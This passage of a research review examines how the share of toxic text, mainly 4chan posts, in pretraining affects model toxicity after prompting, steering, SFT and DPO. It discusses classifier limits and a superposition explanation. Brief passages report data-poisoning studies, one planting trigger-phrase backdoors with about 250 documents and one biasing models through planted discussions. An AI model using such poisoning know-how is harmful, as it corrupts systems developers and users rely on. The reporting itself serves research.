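# Nonmonotonic and Threshold-Shaped Dose-Response Curves for Behavior Data in Pretraining

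## What is varied, what is measured and which shapes can appear

A language model learns most of its behavior from its training text, some of which is bad, such as insults, hate speech, false claims and instructions for crimes. A dose-response curve, a term borrowed from pharmacology, shows how the amount of such text affects the trained model. The dose is the amount of one kind of text in the training data, and the response is a measured behavior, such as how toxic the model's output is. Each point on the curve requires training at least one model, so published curves tend to have few points.

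Developers who filter their data usually expect more bad text to produce a worse model. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) fits that expectation, since models tended to be less toxic when their training text was filtered more strongly for toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a nonmonotonic curve, meaning one that changes direction. Mixing a moderate share of posts from the forum 4chan into the training data made the model easier to detoxify afterwards, but a larger share reversed part of that gain. Other experiments have found threshold-shaped curves, which stay nearly flat until the dose passes some point and then move quickly.

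### Pretraining, post-training and steering

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text of billions or trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior with far less data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example answers to imitate. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

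Steering leaves the weights alone. It changes the activations, the numbers that a model computes on its way from the input to the next token. The method that matters most here is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, devised to make models more truthful. It acts on attention heads, the small units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Applied to toxicity, it goes like this:

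1. Run labeled texts, some toxic and some not, through the model and record what each head puts out at the last token.
2. For each head, fit a linear probe: a simple classifier that guesses the label from the head's output $x$ as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x)$. Test it on texts held back from the fitting.
3. Keep the $K$ heads whose probes do best.
4. While the model writes, replace the output $x$ of each chosen head with $x + \alpha\sigma\theta$, at every token. Here $\theta$ is a direction that separates the two classes, pointing toward the non-toxic side, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push.

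In the original work on truthfulness, probes on many heads did no better than chance and the best reached 83.3% accuracy, so ITI steers only a few heads. In the 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues steered 30 of the model's 384 heads, at strengths of 4, 8 and 12.

Steering can therefore work only as well as the direction $\theta$ separates toxic from non-toxic text, and pretraining data could plausibly improve or worsen that separation. Stronger steering also disturbs the rest of the model's language. A set of models has a separate steered curve for each steering strength, and a fair comparison has to track how much general ability the models lose to steering.

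### How toxicity becomes a number

Researchers usually give the model a prompt and have a classifier score its continuation. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, cut each one in half, and used the first half as the prompt. They drew 25 continuations per prompt and reported the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged across prompts, and the chance that at least one continuation scored 0.5 or higher.

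Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* by using the language model GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half of them toxic and half benign. About 98.2% of the statements contain no slurs or other profanity, so the hostility in the toxic ones usually comes from their meaning. Human annotators rated part of the set, so ToxiGen can also be used to test whether a model can tell toxic statements from harmless ones. For the 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues drew 3,000 prompts from each dataset and reported toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

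The grader is usually Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service's own description, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Gehman and colleagues checked the scores against their own judgment on 100 texts written by GPT-2 and found 80% agreement. They also interpreted a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reject that interpretation because Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half clean, unlike any real body of text.

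The dispute over calibration matters little for dose-response work, which depends on whether one model scores above another. Two other problems in the same review are worse. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change, and when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labeled toxic fell by a net 49%, so points scored in different years should not be plotted on one curve. The classifier also systematically misses implicit hate. A detoxified model that replaced slurs with veiled contempt would score better without being less hateful, and ToxiGen's prompts invite that kind of continuation. Researchers can rescore old outputs only until December 31, 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

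### What counts as a dose

A dose can be measured as a share of the training tokens or as a count of documents, and the evidence does not favor one unit for every behavior. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data up to 256 times each. At the same number of repeats, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized them less well than one trained on 100 billion, so the share matters for memorization. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that teach a model to print gibberish after a trigger phrase. There the count mattered, since 100 documents failed and 250 worked in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the dose were plotted as a share, that threshold would move toward zero as the training set grew.

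Researchers can also reach a given share of toxic text either by adding it to a fixed clean corpus, as in the 4chan experiment, or by replacing clean text with it. Starting with 20 billion clean tokens, they need $20s/(1-s)$ billion toxic tokens to reach a share $s$ of the total by adding, but only $20s$ billion by replacing.

| Toxic share of total | Method | Clean tokens (billions) | Toxic tokens (billions) | Total (billions) |
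|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | either | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10% | adding | 20 | 2.2 | 22.2 |
| 10% | replacing | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 25% | adding | 20 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| 25% | replacing | 15 | 5 | 20 |

At 25% toxic text, both models train on the same mixture, but the "adding" model trains on a third more of it. If it beats the clean model, longer training could be the reason, and if the "replacing" model does worse than the clean one, the cause could be the missing 5 billion clean tokens. Both designs are valid, but they measure different effects, and near a shallow turning point the choice between them could decide which way the curve seems to bend. A smaller problem is that "share" is ambiguous, since toxic text equal to 25% of the *clean* tokens is only 20% of the total.

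The distinction hardly matters when the dose is very small. Wei and colleagues kept the length of the training sequences fixed, so their insertions displaced ordinary text, but the insertions totaled only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. It matters more for filtering. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed documents above a series of toxicity scores from the web corpus C4. The mildest filter kept 98% of the data and the strictest kept 61%. Most of what the strictest filter removed scored well below the top of the toxicity scale, and the researchers acknowledge that the accompanying drop in question-answering performance may come from having less data overall.

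Experimenters also choose when in training the texts appear. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the same texts throughout training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI systems affects the behavior of models trained on it, examines late placement because a developer could then treat an existing base model without pretraining it again.

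Timing and amount are easy to confuse. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe text only, then added rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, or never. A later start also meant fewer tokens of the new material. They report that safety did not rise steadily with the number of those tokens, and take this as a sign that timing itself matters. That may be right, but a dose-response curve with a peak in the middle would also produce these results, and the design cannot separate the two explanations.

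### Three outcomes from one dose

Researchers have described three different measurements as the effect of bad data. The first is the base model's behavior, such as how toxic its continuations are. The second is the model's behavior after post-training or under steering, which is closer to what users see. The third is the model's ability to recognize bad text, which researchers test by prompting it for a label, fine-tuning it on a labeling task, or fitting probes to its activations.

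Different measures of toxicity can move in opposite directions. As Longpre and colleagues filtered out more toxic text, their models generated less of it but also got worse at identifying it. The model that identified toxic text best was trained on data filtered to remove the *least* toxic documents. In the 4chan experiment, increasing the dose over a certain range made the base model more toxic and the steered model less toxic.

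Post-training can also flatten a dose-response curve without reversing its direction. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with planted public discussions that favor one entity over another. In a model of 65 million parameters, planted shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% raised the base model's preference for the favored entity by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. After SFT, the same doses raised it by 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. About 40% of the effect of the highest dose therefore survived SFT, compared with less than 15% in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A researcher who tested only the larger models after SFT could easily conclude that the dose had very little effect.

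Post-training does not always improve on the base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI was slightly more misaligned after post-training than before. The paper's proposed explanation is that the pretraining text dealt with deception and power-seeking, while the post-training data dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity.

Sam and colleagues give perhaps the clearest case of conflicting results across outcomes. With ordinary sampling, their base models were safest when the new material was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. But probes separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had the material from the start. The best dose or timing therefore depends on which outcome is measured.

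### The shapes

In the formulas, $x$ is the dose and $y$ is the measured behavior. The other letters are constants, and $b$, $c$ and $k$ are positive. The formula for each one-way shape gives the rising version, and the falling version is its mirror image.

| Shape | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | never changes direction | $y(x_1) \le y(x_2)$ whenever $x_1 < x_2$ |
| Saturating | moves fast at first, then levels off | $y = a + b(1 - e^{-x/c})$ |
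| U-shaped | falls to a lowest point at $m$, then rises | $y = a + b(x - m)^2$ |
| Inverted U | rises to a highest point at $m$, then falls | $y = a - b(x - m)^2$ |
| Threshold (S-shaped) | nearly flat, then steep around $t$, then flat again | $y = a + \dfrac{b}{1 + e^{-k(x - t)}}$ |

Saturating and threshold curves are also monotone, so a threshold is not evidence of a turning point. The parabolas are only the simplest curves that turn, and a real nonmonotonic curve could fall steeply and rise back slowly. In the last formula, $k$ sets the steepness, and when it is small the curve changes too gradually to have a clear threshold.

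The apparent shape of a dose-response curve depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Experiments with very small doses often space them by factors of ten and plot them on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, a straight line, with every extra document having the same effect, looks flat for a long stretch and then rises steeply. The curve $y = x/(x + c)$ is a stronger example, because it is steepest at the first dose and then saturates when plotted against $x$, but is exactly an S-curve when plotted against $\log x$. A turning point is less sensitive to the scale, since stretching the axis can move it sideways but cannot remove it.

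No choice of axis can make up for a narrow range of doses. A U-curve sampled only to the left of $m$ looks like a steady fall, and a threshold curve sampled only below $t$ looks like no effect.

### Why the shape matters

"Remove as much as possible" is the right rule if harm always rises with the dose, ignoring any loss of other abilities from filtering. On a saturating curve, the last traces cause most of the harm, so going from 5% to 4% achieves little and going from 1% to zero achieves a lot. On a threshold curve, removing more data has almost no effect when the dose is already far below $t$, or when it stays far above $t$. If harm follows a U, the rule fails because lowering the dose below $m$ makes the model worse. If harm follows an inverted U, a partial cleanup can be worse than none.

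Whether results at two doses predict the result at a third also depends on the shape of the curve. As an invented example, suppose a steered model scores 20 for toxicity with no toxic text in pretraining and 12 with a 10% share. At a 20% share, a straight line predicts 4, a curve that has already leveled off predicts about 12, and a symmetric U with its lowest point at 10% predicts 20, the same as with no toxic text. All three curves fit both measurements, so distinguishing them requires a third dose, and the gaps between their predictions must be larger than the differences between models trained identically except for the random seed.

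Developers rarely test that third dose on a full-size model, because each dose requires another pretraining run. Instead, they fit a formula to results from small models and extrapolate, as with data mixing laws, which predict a model's loss from the share of training data that comes from each source. A formula that can only rise or only fall will miss any change of direction in the actual results.

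## Pretraining on rising shares of toxic text

The clearest report of a turning point is the 4chan experiment that Li and colleagues presented at ICML 2025. They hypothesized that if a model is pretrained on little toxic text, the direction for toxicity in its activations may overlap with the directions for unrelated concepts, so pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs those concepts. More toxic text should separate the directions. The base model would become more toxic, but its toxicity would be easier to remove afterwards. They first explored this hypothesis with a toy transformer.

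### The models and the doses

To test this, Li and colleagues pretrained models with the architecture of OLMo-1B, a small language model with public weights, training data and code. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and added 4chan posts at shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models per dose with different random seeds, for a total of 12 runs. They call 25% exaggerated and advise against it in practice, but they wanted a range wide enough to contain the best dose.

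The dose labels are approximate. The total would be 26.8 billion tokens if 4chan text made up 25% of all tokens, or 25.1 billion if it equaled 25% of the clean tokens. The reported total is 25.7 billion, which makes the 4chan share about 21.8%. This affects where a turning point lies but not whether there is one, since the doses keep their order. The model size is also uncertain. Li and colleagues describe 24 layers with a hidden size of 1,024, which works out to roughly 350 million parameters rather than a billion.

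They also measured cross-entropy loss on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. This second measure is needed because a model could get a good toxicity score by writing nonsense. A loss of $L$ means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^L$ equally likely tokens, so a rise from 2.6 to 3.2 increases the number of tokens from about 13 to about 25.

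### Toxicity under prompting and steering

Without any detoxification, toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts rose with the dose from 0% to 20%. With steering, it fell until the dose reached 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the level of the clean model. Li and colleagues saw this pattern at all three steering strengths. They give exact steered scores for two of the six doses, 0% and 10% (RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts):

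| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10%: ToxiGen | 10%: RTP | 10%: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

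"Prompting" means the model first received an instruction to keep its output respectful, unbiased and free of toxic content. This is the simplest comparison in the table because both models ended up with the same loss. On both sets of prompts, the 10% model was more toxic than the clean model without the instruction and less toxic with it. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction barely changed the clean model's score but nearly halved the 10% model's.

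Comparing the two models at equal steering strength is misleading, because the same strength raised their losses by different amounts. Strong steering lowered the 10% model's ToxiGen score to 2.63 but raised its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer, and the 10% model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen. With weak steering it scored 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model with strong steering scored 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. Linear interpolation between the clean model's weak and medium results gives a score of about 34.5 at a loss of 2.65, more than twice the 10% model's score.

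On RealToxicityPrompts, much of this advantage disappears. By the same kind of interpolation, the clean model would score about 24 at a loss of 2.65, against 20.09 for the 10% model. At a loss of 2.85, it would score about 14.7, close to the 10% model's 14.28. Li and colleagues write that the weakly steered 10% model detoxified better than every baseline, but this holds only on ToxiGen. On RealToxicityPrompts, the strongly steered clean model scored lower than the weakly steered 10% model, though at a much higher loss. Li and colleagues fitted their head probes to ToxiGen statements, so if they steered along the probes' directions, ToxiGen was the easier test for their method.

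Two of the other baselines, MEDA and INST, also change the pretraining data, by attaching toxicity labels to the texts. Both later prompt the model with the label for harmless text. On ToxiGen they scored 22.02 and 18.99, fairly close to the weakly steered 10% model. On RealToxicityPrompts they scored 28.32 and 30.09, little better than an untreated clean model.

The published curve of steered toxicity against dose may also compare models that were steered by different amounts, even though the steering strength $\alpha$ is fixed. ITI shifts each head's activations by $\alpha\sigma\theta$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the activations along the toxicity direction $\theta$. If 4chan text widens that spread, the same $\alpha$ moves the activations further. The losses are consistent with this, since strong steering added 0.28 to the loss of the clean model and 0.61 to that of the 10% model.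 Comparing the models at equal loss would avoid the problem, but Li and colleagues do not give the steered losses at the other four doses.

### Toxicity after fine-tuning

Besides steering, Li and colleagues tried the two standard methods for making a model behave, SFT and DPO, on models pretrained on up to 20% 4chan text. For SFT they used Tulu V2 and then three more collections of general instructions, web questions and code. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a set of answers ranked by quality. These datasets are general-purpose, so any detoxification is mostly a side effect.

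| Method | 4chan share | ToxiGen | RTP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 |
| SFT | 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 |
| SFT | 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| SFT | 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 |
| SFT | 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 5% | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| DPO | 15% | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| DPO | 20% | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

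The DPO results are the best evidence in the paper that some 4chan text helps. With 10% 4chan data, the model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half that of the clean model. Their losses differed by only 0.02, so the comparison needs no correction for damaged language. The DPO results also provide evidence of a benefit on this prompt set, where steering did not. After SFT the benefit was much smaller, about 2 points on either prompt set.

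All four columns of toxicity scores fall and then rise, but they do not agree on the best dose. On ToxiGen the lowest score lies at 15% after both SFT and DPO, and on RealToxicityPrompts it lies at 10%. Steered toxicity on ToxiGen was also lowest at 10%. The scores at 10% and 15% never differ by more than 0.6 points after fine-tuning, so the table is better evidence for a flat bottom somewhere in that range than for a particular optimum. (Curves fitted to these ten rows would have to locate the minimum from very little information.)

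Toxicity rose much less than it fell. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen dropped by 12 points between 0% and 15% toxic text, then rose by 2.5 points between 15% and 20%. On RealToxicityPrompts, it dropped by 16.7 points and then rose by 3. After SFT, it rose by less than 1 point on both benchmarks.

### What changed inside the models

If the hypothesis about representations is right, probes should separate toxic from harmless text better in models that saw more toxic text. Li and colleagues tested this in the clean model and the 25% model by fitting a probe for every attention head on four fifths of 8,960 human-labeled ToxiGen statements and testing it on the rest. Average accuracy was higher in the 25% model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points ($p = 0.0002$). This average gain is small, but the 25% model also had more heads with high accuracy,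 which matters because ITI steers only the most accurate heads.

The small $p$-value should not carry much weight. It comes from comparing heads, and heads in the same network share a training run, so the test does not measure how much the result would vary across new runs. A bigger limitation is that the probes were compared only at 0% and 25%. They were better at 25%, but steering worked less well at 25% than at 10%. Better separation can explain why steered toxicity fell, but it would explain the later rise only if separation peaked near 10% and then declined. Probing the models at the intermediate doses would test that.

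Li and colleagues also fitted probes to whole layers of the same two models, using a dataset of toxic comments from Jigsaw. They then listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the resulting toxicity direction. By their count, about 6 of the 50 were toxic for the clean model and about 11 for the 25% model. The measure is loose, because many of the tokens are fragments such as "clud" and "oly", and a reader has to decide which of the rest are toxic.

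The models' ability to recognize toxic text when asked also improved steadily as the share of toxic text in pretraining rose. After four worked examples, each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. The improvement matches Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering toxic text out of C4 made models worse at recognizing it.

General ability barely moved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Li and colleagues compared checkpoints that had trained on the same number of tokens:

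| 4chan share | MMLU accuracy (%) | Difference from the clean model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2 | – |
| 5% | 31.5 | +0.3 |
| 10% | 32.1 | +0.9 |
| 15% | 32.4 | +1.2 |
| 20% | 32.8 | +1.6 |
| 25% | 31.4 | +0.2 |

This is an inverted U, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only 1.6 points. Li and colleagues describe it in one place as a gain in general ability from a moderate dose and in another as evidence that ability hardly changed. The second description is safer, since average accuracy on eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52% at every dose.

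One of those eight, BoolQ, is a reason to be cautious about curves with six doses. Accuracy on this set of yes-or-no questions about short passages fell from 58% with no 4chan text to 50% at the 10% dose, then rose to 57% at 20%. The curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at the same dose where steered toxicity was lowest, and there is no obvious reason for it.

The last test was a red-teaming attack with 200 adversarial prompts. With strong steering, the attack success rate was 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. This is a difference of only 15 prompts, which could be due to chance.

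### How secure the benefit is

The results support the claims that some toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify and that too much reverses part of the gain. The effects are larger for the first claim. The model trained on 10% toxic text had a lower toxicity score than the clean model on both sets of prompts under prompting, SFT, DPO and every strength of steering. Li and colleagues chose this model for the main comparison after seeing that it did best on ToxiGen, which slightly exaggerates its advantage. They also used only two seeds, but both limitations hardly matter when the gaps are 10 to 20 points. It is harder to say what caused the gaps.

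Longer training is one possible explanation for the benefit, since the 10% model saw roughly 2 billion more tokens than the clean one. Li and colleagues compare the models at equal tokens on MMLU but mention no such comparison for toxicity. However, before any treatment, the 10% model predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the clean model, with a loss of 2.62 against 2.60. The extra tokens had not made it a better language model in general, so they are unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

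A direct check would be to lengthen the clean run with the same number of extra C4 tokens. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on image-generating models in *No Safe Dose*. When they doubled the length of training while holding the share of unsafe training images at 0.6%, the share of unsafe outputs hardly changed, going from 18.4% to 18.8%. Language models may behave differently, but the check requires only one more long run.

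The 4chan text is a more serious problem, because it differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. For *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) collected 134.5 million posts from a single board, "Politically Incorrect" or /pol/, dating from June 2016 to November 2019. Most of it is political argument among anonymous strangers, in a conversational form that is much rarer in a general web corpus. Training on that style might make a model easier to prompt or fine-tune even if none of the posts were hostile.

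Li and colleagues treat 4chan as almost completely toxic, but *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020), a study of the forum Voat, points to a much lower figure. In Voat's general discussion areas, 39.9% of posts had a toxicity score above 0.5, and the share on 4chan's /pol/ board was very similar. By that standard, a "10% toxic" mixture contains about 4% toxic text. The horizontal axis of the curve therefore shows the share of 4chan text rather than the share of toxic text. This is a much bigger problem for the claim that toxic text helps than for the claim that 4chan text helps.

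Researchers could separate the two by pretraining on a detoxified copy of the forum. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite pairs of messages from 100,000 threads in the same /pol/ dataset, aiming to remove the toxicity while keeping any useful knowledge. If models pretrained on such rewrites were just as easy to detoxify as models pretrained on the originals, toxicity would not be the cause. The sample is far too small for a dose of 2 billion tokens, so someone would first have to rewrite much more of the forum.

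The steered models may score better without being less hateful. Every toxicity score in the experiment comes from Perspective API, which has a known bias against words for identities. Hartmann and colleagues note that in Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" were scored as toxic. The tokens closest to the toxicity direction in the 25% model include "Jew" and "Jews". Steering away from that direction might therefore make a model avoid naming Jews, which could lower its Perspective score even if the model were no less hateful toward them.

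Such an artifact would be strongest on ToxiGen, where the prompts are all about minority groups and the steering advantage was largest. It is much less likely to explain the DPO results on RealToxicityPrompts, whose prompts come from general web text. The classifier's weakness at detecting implicit hate is also a concern, since a model trained on millions of 4chan posts may have learned more coded ways to express hostility. Human ratings of a few hundred continuations from each model would largely resolve both doubts.

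### How secure the upturn is

The evidence that too much toxic text hurts is weaker, mainly because the effects are small and there are only two runs per dose. Li and colleagues do not publish the variation between seeds for the fine-tuned models, so suppose for illustration that it has a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two doses, each averaged over $n$ runs, then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ points, which is 1 point for two runs. The 2.5-point rise after DPO would probably be real. The 0.75-point rise after SFT would be well within the noise and would need about 15 runs per dose to reach two standard errors.

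The four columns that rise between 15% and 20% come from the same pretrained models, so they would all rise together if the two runs at 20% happened to turn out badly. Bad luck at a single dose could not explain the steered curves, which extend to 25% and show toxicity staying higher above 10% than at 10%. However, these curves compare doses at a fixed $\alpha$, so part of the rise could come from a weaker push at the higher doses. The methods also differ at 15%, where steering worked less well than at 10% while SFT and DPO did marginally better on ToxiGen.

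All the models saw the same amount of C4, so a shortage of clean text cannot explain the upturn at high doses. The style of the 4chan posts could still have caused a general decline in language skills. After SFT, the loss on OpenWebText rose slightly with every increase in dose, from 2.68 to 2.75, and a model that predicts ordinary text less well might also respond less well to detoxification, for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Scorer errors are a smaller concern for the upturn than for the benefit, because they would have to change direction at around the 10% dose to produce the upturn by themselves.

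Testing a single model size limits both claims. It matters more for the upturn, because a developer who wanted to act on it would need to know where it begins. Li and colleagues say that 10% is the best dose for their small models and datasets and that practitioners should find their own. A larger model has more room to represent different concepts separately, and the experiment can't show whether its turning point would be higher, lower, or outside any dose a developer would consider.

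### Replications and replies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the dose sweep in a language model. Each run finished within 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so all 12 runs took at most 2,304 chip-hours. Many university groups could run more seeds at the 10% and 20% doses and add a control with neutral forum text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which found evidence against filtering web text when training data are scarce, cites the 4chan result as counterintuitive.

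Among later studies, the image study by Friedrich and colleagues comes closest to a dose sweep. They trained four versions of a text-to-image model on about 8 million images each, of which 0%, 1.2%, 5% or 9.6% were unsafe, such as those showing violence or nudity. They then generated 10,000 images with each version, mostly from prompts designed to bring out unsafe content. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4%, a saturating curve with no turning point. A second training seed reproduced the rates at 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% to within 0.4 percentage points.

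They also checked whether further training changed the order of the models. Fine-tuning on a small set of attractive, safe images made every model less safe, and at full scale the cleanest model worsened most, from 16.6% to 25.3% unsafe outputs. It was still safer than the 9.6% model, though its lead shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points. If a moderate dose of bad data made *any* later training work better, the order should have changed.

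This does not contradict the 4chan result. The fine-tuning images were chosen for their looks, so no step in the procedure corresponds to steering a model away from toxicity. The first part of the study measures something closer to the toxicity of a base model, which also rose with the dose in the 4chan experiment. The category closest to toxic text, images of hate or humiliation, was also an exception, since its rate did not rise steadily with the dose and had no significant correlation with it.

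In a language-model replication, it would be worth scoring every output with several classifiers, as Friedrich and colleagues did in the image study. The clean model's rate of unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across their four classifiers, but all four ranked the full-size datasets with 0%, 1.2% and 5% unsafe images in the same order. When classifiers agree in this way, the shape of a curve no longer depends on the quirks of a single one.

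*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the most substantial reply to Li and colleagues, addresses how far their idea extends. It reports that removing text related to biological threats from pretraining data produced models that lacked the dangerous knowledge and were hard to tamper with afterwards, a success that the "bad data" hypothesis does not fully explain. The paper suggests that filtering can protect durably against unwanted scientific knowledge, even if it does not do so against toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. This distinction is plausible, because a model can pick up a hostile tone from a few examples but cannot easily reconstruct a detailed laboratory procedure it has never seen. If the distinction holds, the 4chan curve does not justify leaving weapons information in a training corpus.

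## Why the curve might turn: toy models and synthetic worlds

A dose-response curve can change direction even if none of the trends behind it reverses. In the 4chan experiment, more 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but it also allowed detoxification to remove a larger share of that toxicity. As the amount of 4chan text increases, toxicity after detoxification falls while the improvement in detoxification outweighs the added toxicity, and rises once the added toxicity is greater.

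### Two opposing effects

Let $b(r)$ be the toxicity of the base model at dose $r$, and let $e(r)$ be the fraction of it that steering removes. The steered toxicity is then

$$T(r) = b(r)\,(1 - e(r)).$$

Suppose that both $b$ and $e$ rise with the dose. By the product rule, $T' = b'(1 - e) - b\,e'$, so $T$ falls as long as $b\,e'$ is larger than $b'(1 - e)$. The turning point comes where they are equal:

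$$\frac{b'}{b} = \frac{e'}{1 - e}.$$

The left side is the percentage rate at which base toxicity grows, and the right side is the percentage rate at which the surviving fraction, $1 - e$, shrinks. If $e$ levels off while $b$ keeps growing at a steady percentage rate, the right side drops toward zero and the left side doesn't, so a falling curve must eventually turn upward.

Weak steering on the ToxiGen prompts shows the falling part. It lowered the clean model's score from 41.40 to 36.30, removing about 12%, and the 10% model's score from 49.50 to 16.25, removing about 67%. Base toxicity was therefore 20% higher at the 10% dose, but the surviving fraction was 63% smaller. The same calculation for the other treatments gives these percentages removed:

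| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% dose | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 22% | 41% | under 1% | 46% |
| SFT | 5% | 24% | 10% | 44% |
| DPO | 6% | 45% | 5% | 72% |
| Weak steering | 12% | 67% | 20% | 56% |
| Medium steering | 32% | 83% | 34% | 69% |
| Strong steering | 52% | 95% | 57% | 85% |

Every treatment removed a larger fraction of toxicity from the 10% model, partly because that model started with a higher score. A treatment that brings all models down to the same score removes a larger fraction from one that started higher. After SFT, the clean model scored 39.27 on ToxiGen. Bringing the 10% model down to that score would have required removing 21% of its toxicity, and SFT removed 24%. Matching the clean model's score after weak steering would have required removing 27%, but weak steering removed 67%, so the higher starting score leaves much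 more of that reduction unexplained.

An invented example shows how the rising part can follow. Let base toxicity rise in a straight line through the two measured ToxiGen scores, $b = 41.4 + 0.81r$ with $r$ in percentage points. Let the fraction removed rise from 12% toward a ceiling of 68%, as $e = 0.682 - 0.559\exp(-r/2.5)$. These curves reproduce the measured scores at 0% and 10%, and the other rows follow from the chosen shapes:

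| Dose | Base toxicity | Fraction removed | Steered toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 12.3% | 36.3 |
| 5% | 45.5 | 60.6% | 17.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 67.2% | 16.2 |
| 15% | 53.6 | 68.1% | 17.1 |
| 20% | 57.6 | 68.2% | 18.3 |

The lowest point is at a dose of about 9.3%, although steering never becomes less effective in this example. Li and colleagues interpret their upturn as a sign that too much toxic data can make toxicity harder to steer. That may be true, but the upturn alone isn't enough to show it.

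The DPO results allow a rough check. Between the clean model and the 10% model, base toxicity grew by an average of 9% per five-point step on ToxiGen and 22% on RealToxicityPrompts. If that growth continued and DPO removed a constant fraction of the toxicity, toxicity after DPO should have risen by 9% and 22% between the 15% and 20% doses. It rose by 9% and 21%. The close match is probably partly luck, and it depends on extrapolating base toxicity beyond 10%. Still, it suggests that a more toxic starting point may be enough to explain the upturn after DPO.

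The formula narrows the question to why the fraction removed rises so steeply at low doses, but it doesn't identify a cause. Since $e$ is calculated from $b$ and $T$, the formula fits any pair of curves, including ones produced by the forum's style or by errors in the toxicity classifier.

### More features than dimensions

The proposed explanation starts from how neural networks store concepts. In interpretability research, a feature is a property that a network represents, and researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. A space of $M$ dimensions can hold at most $M$ directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network represents more than $M$ features by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active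 too.

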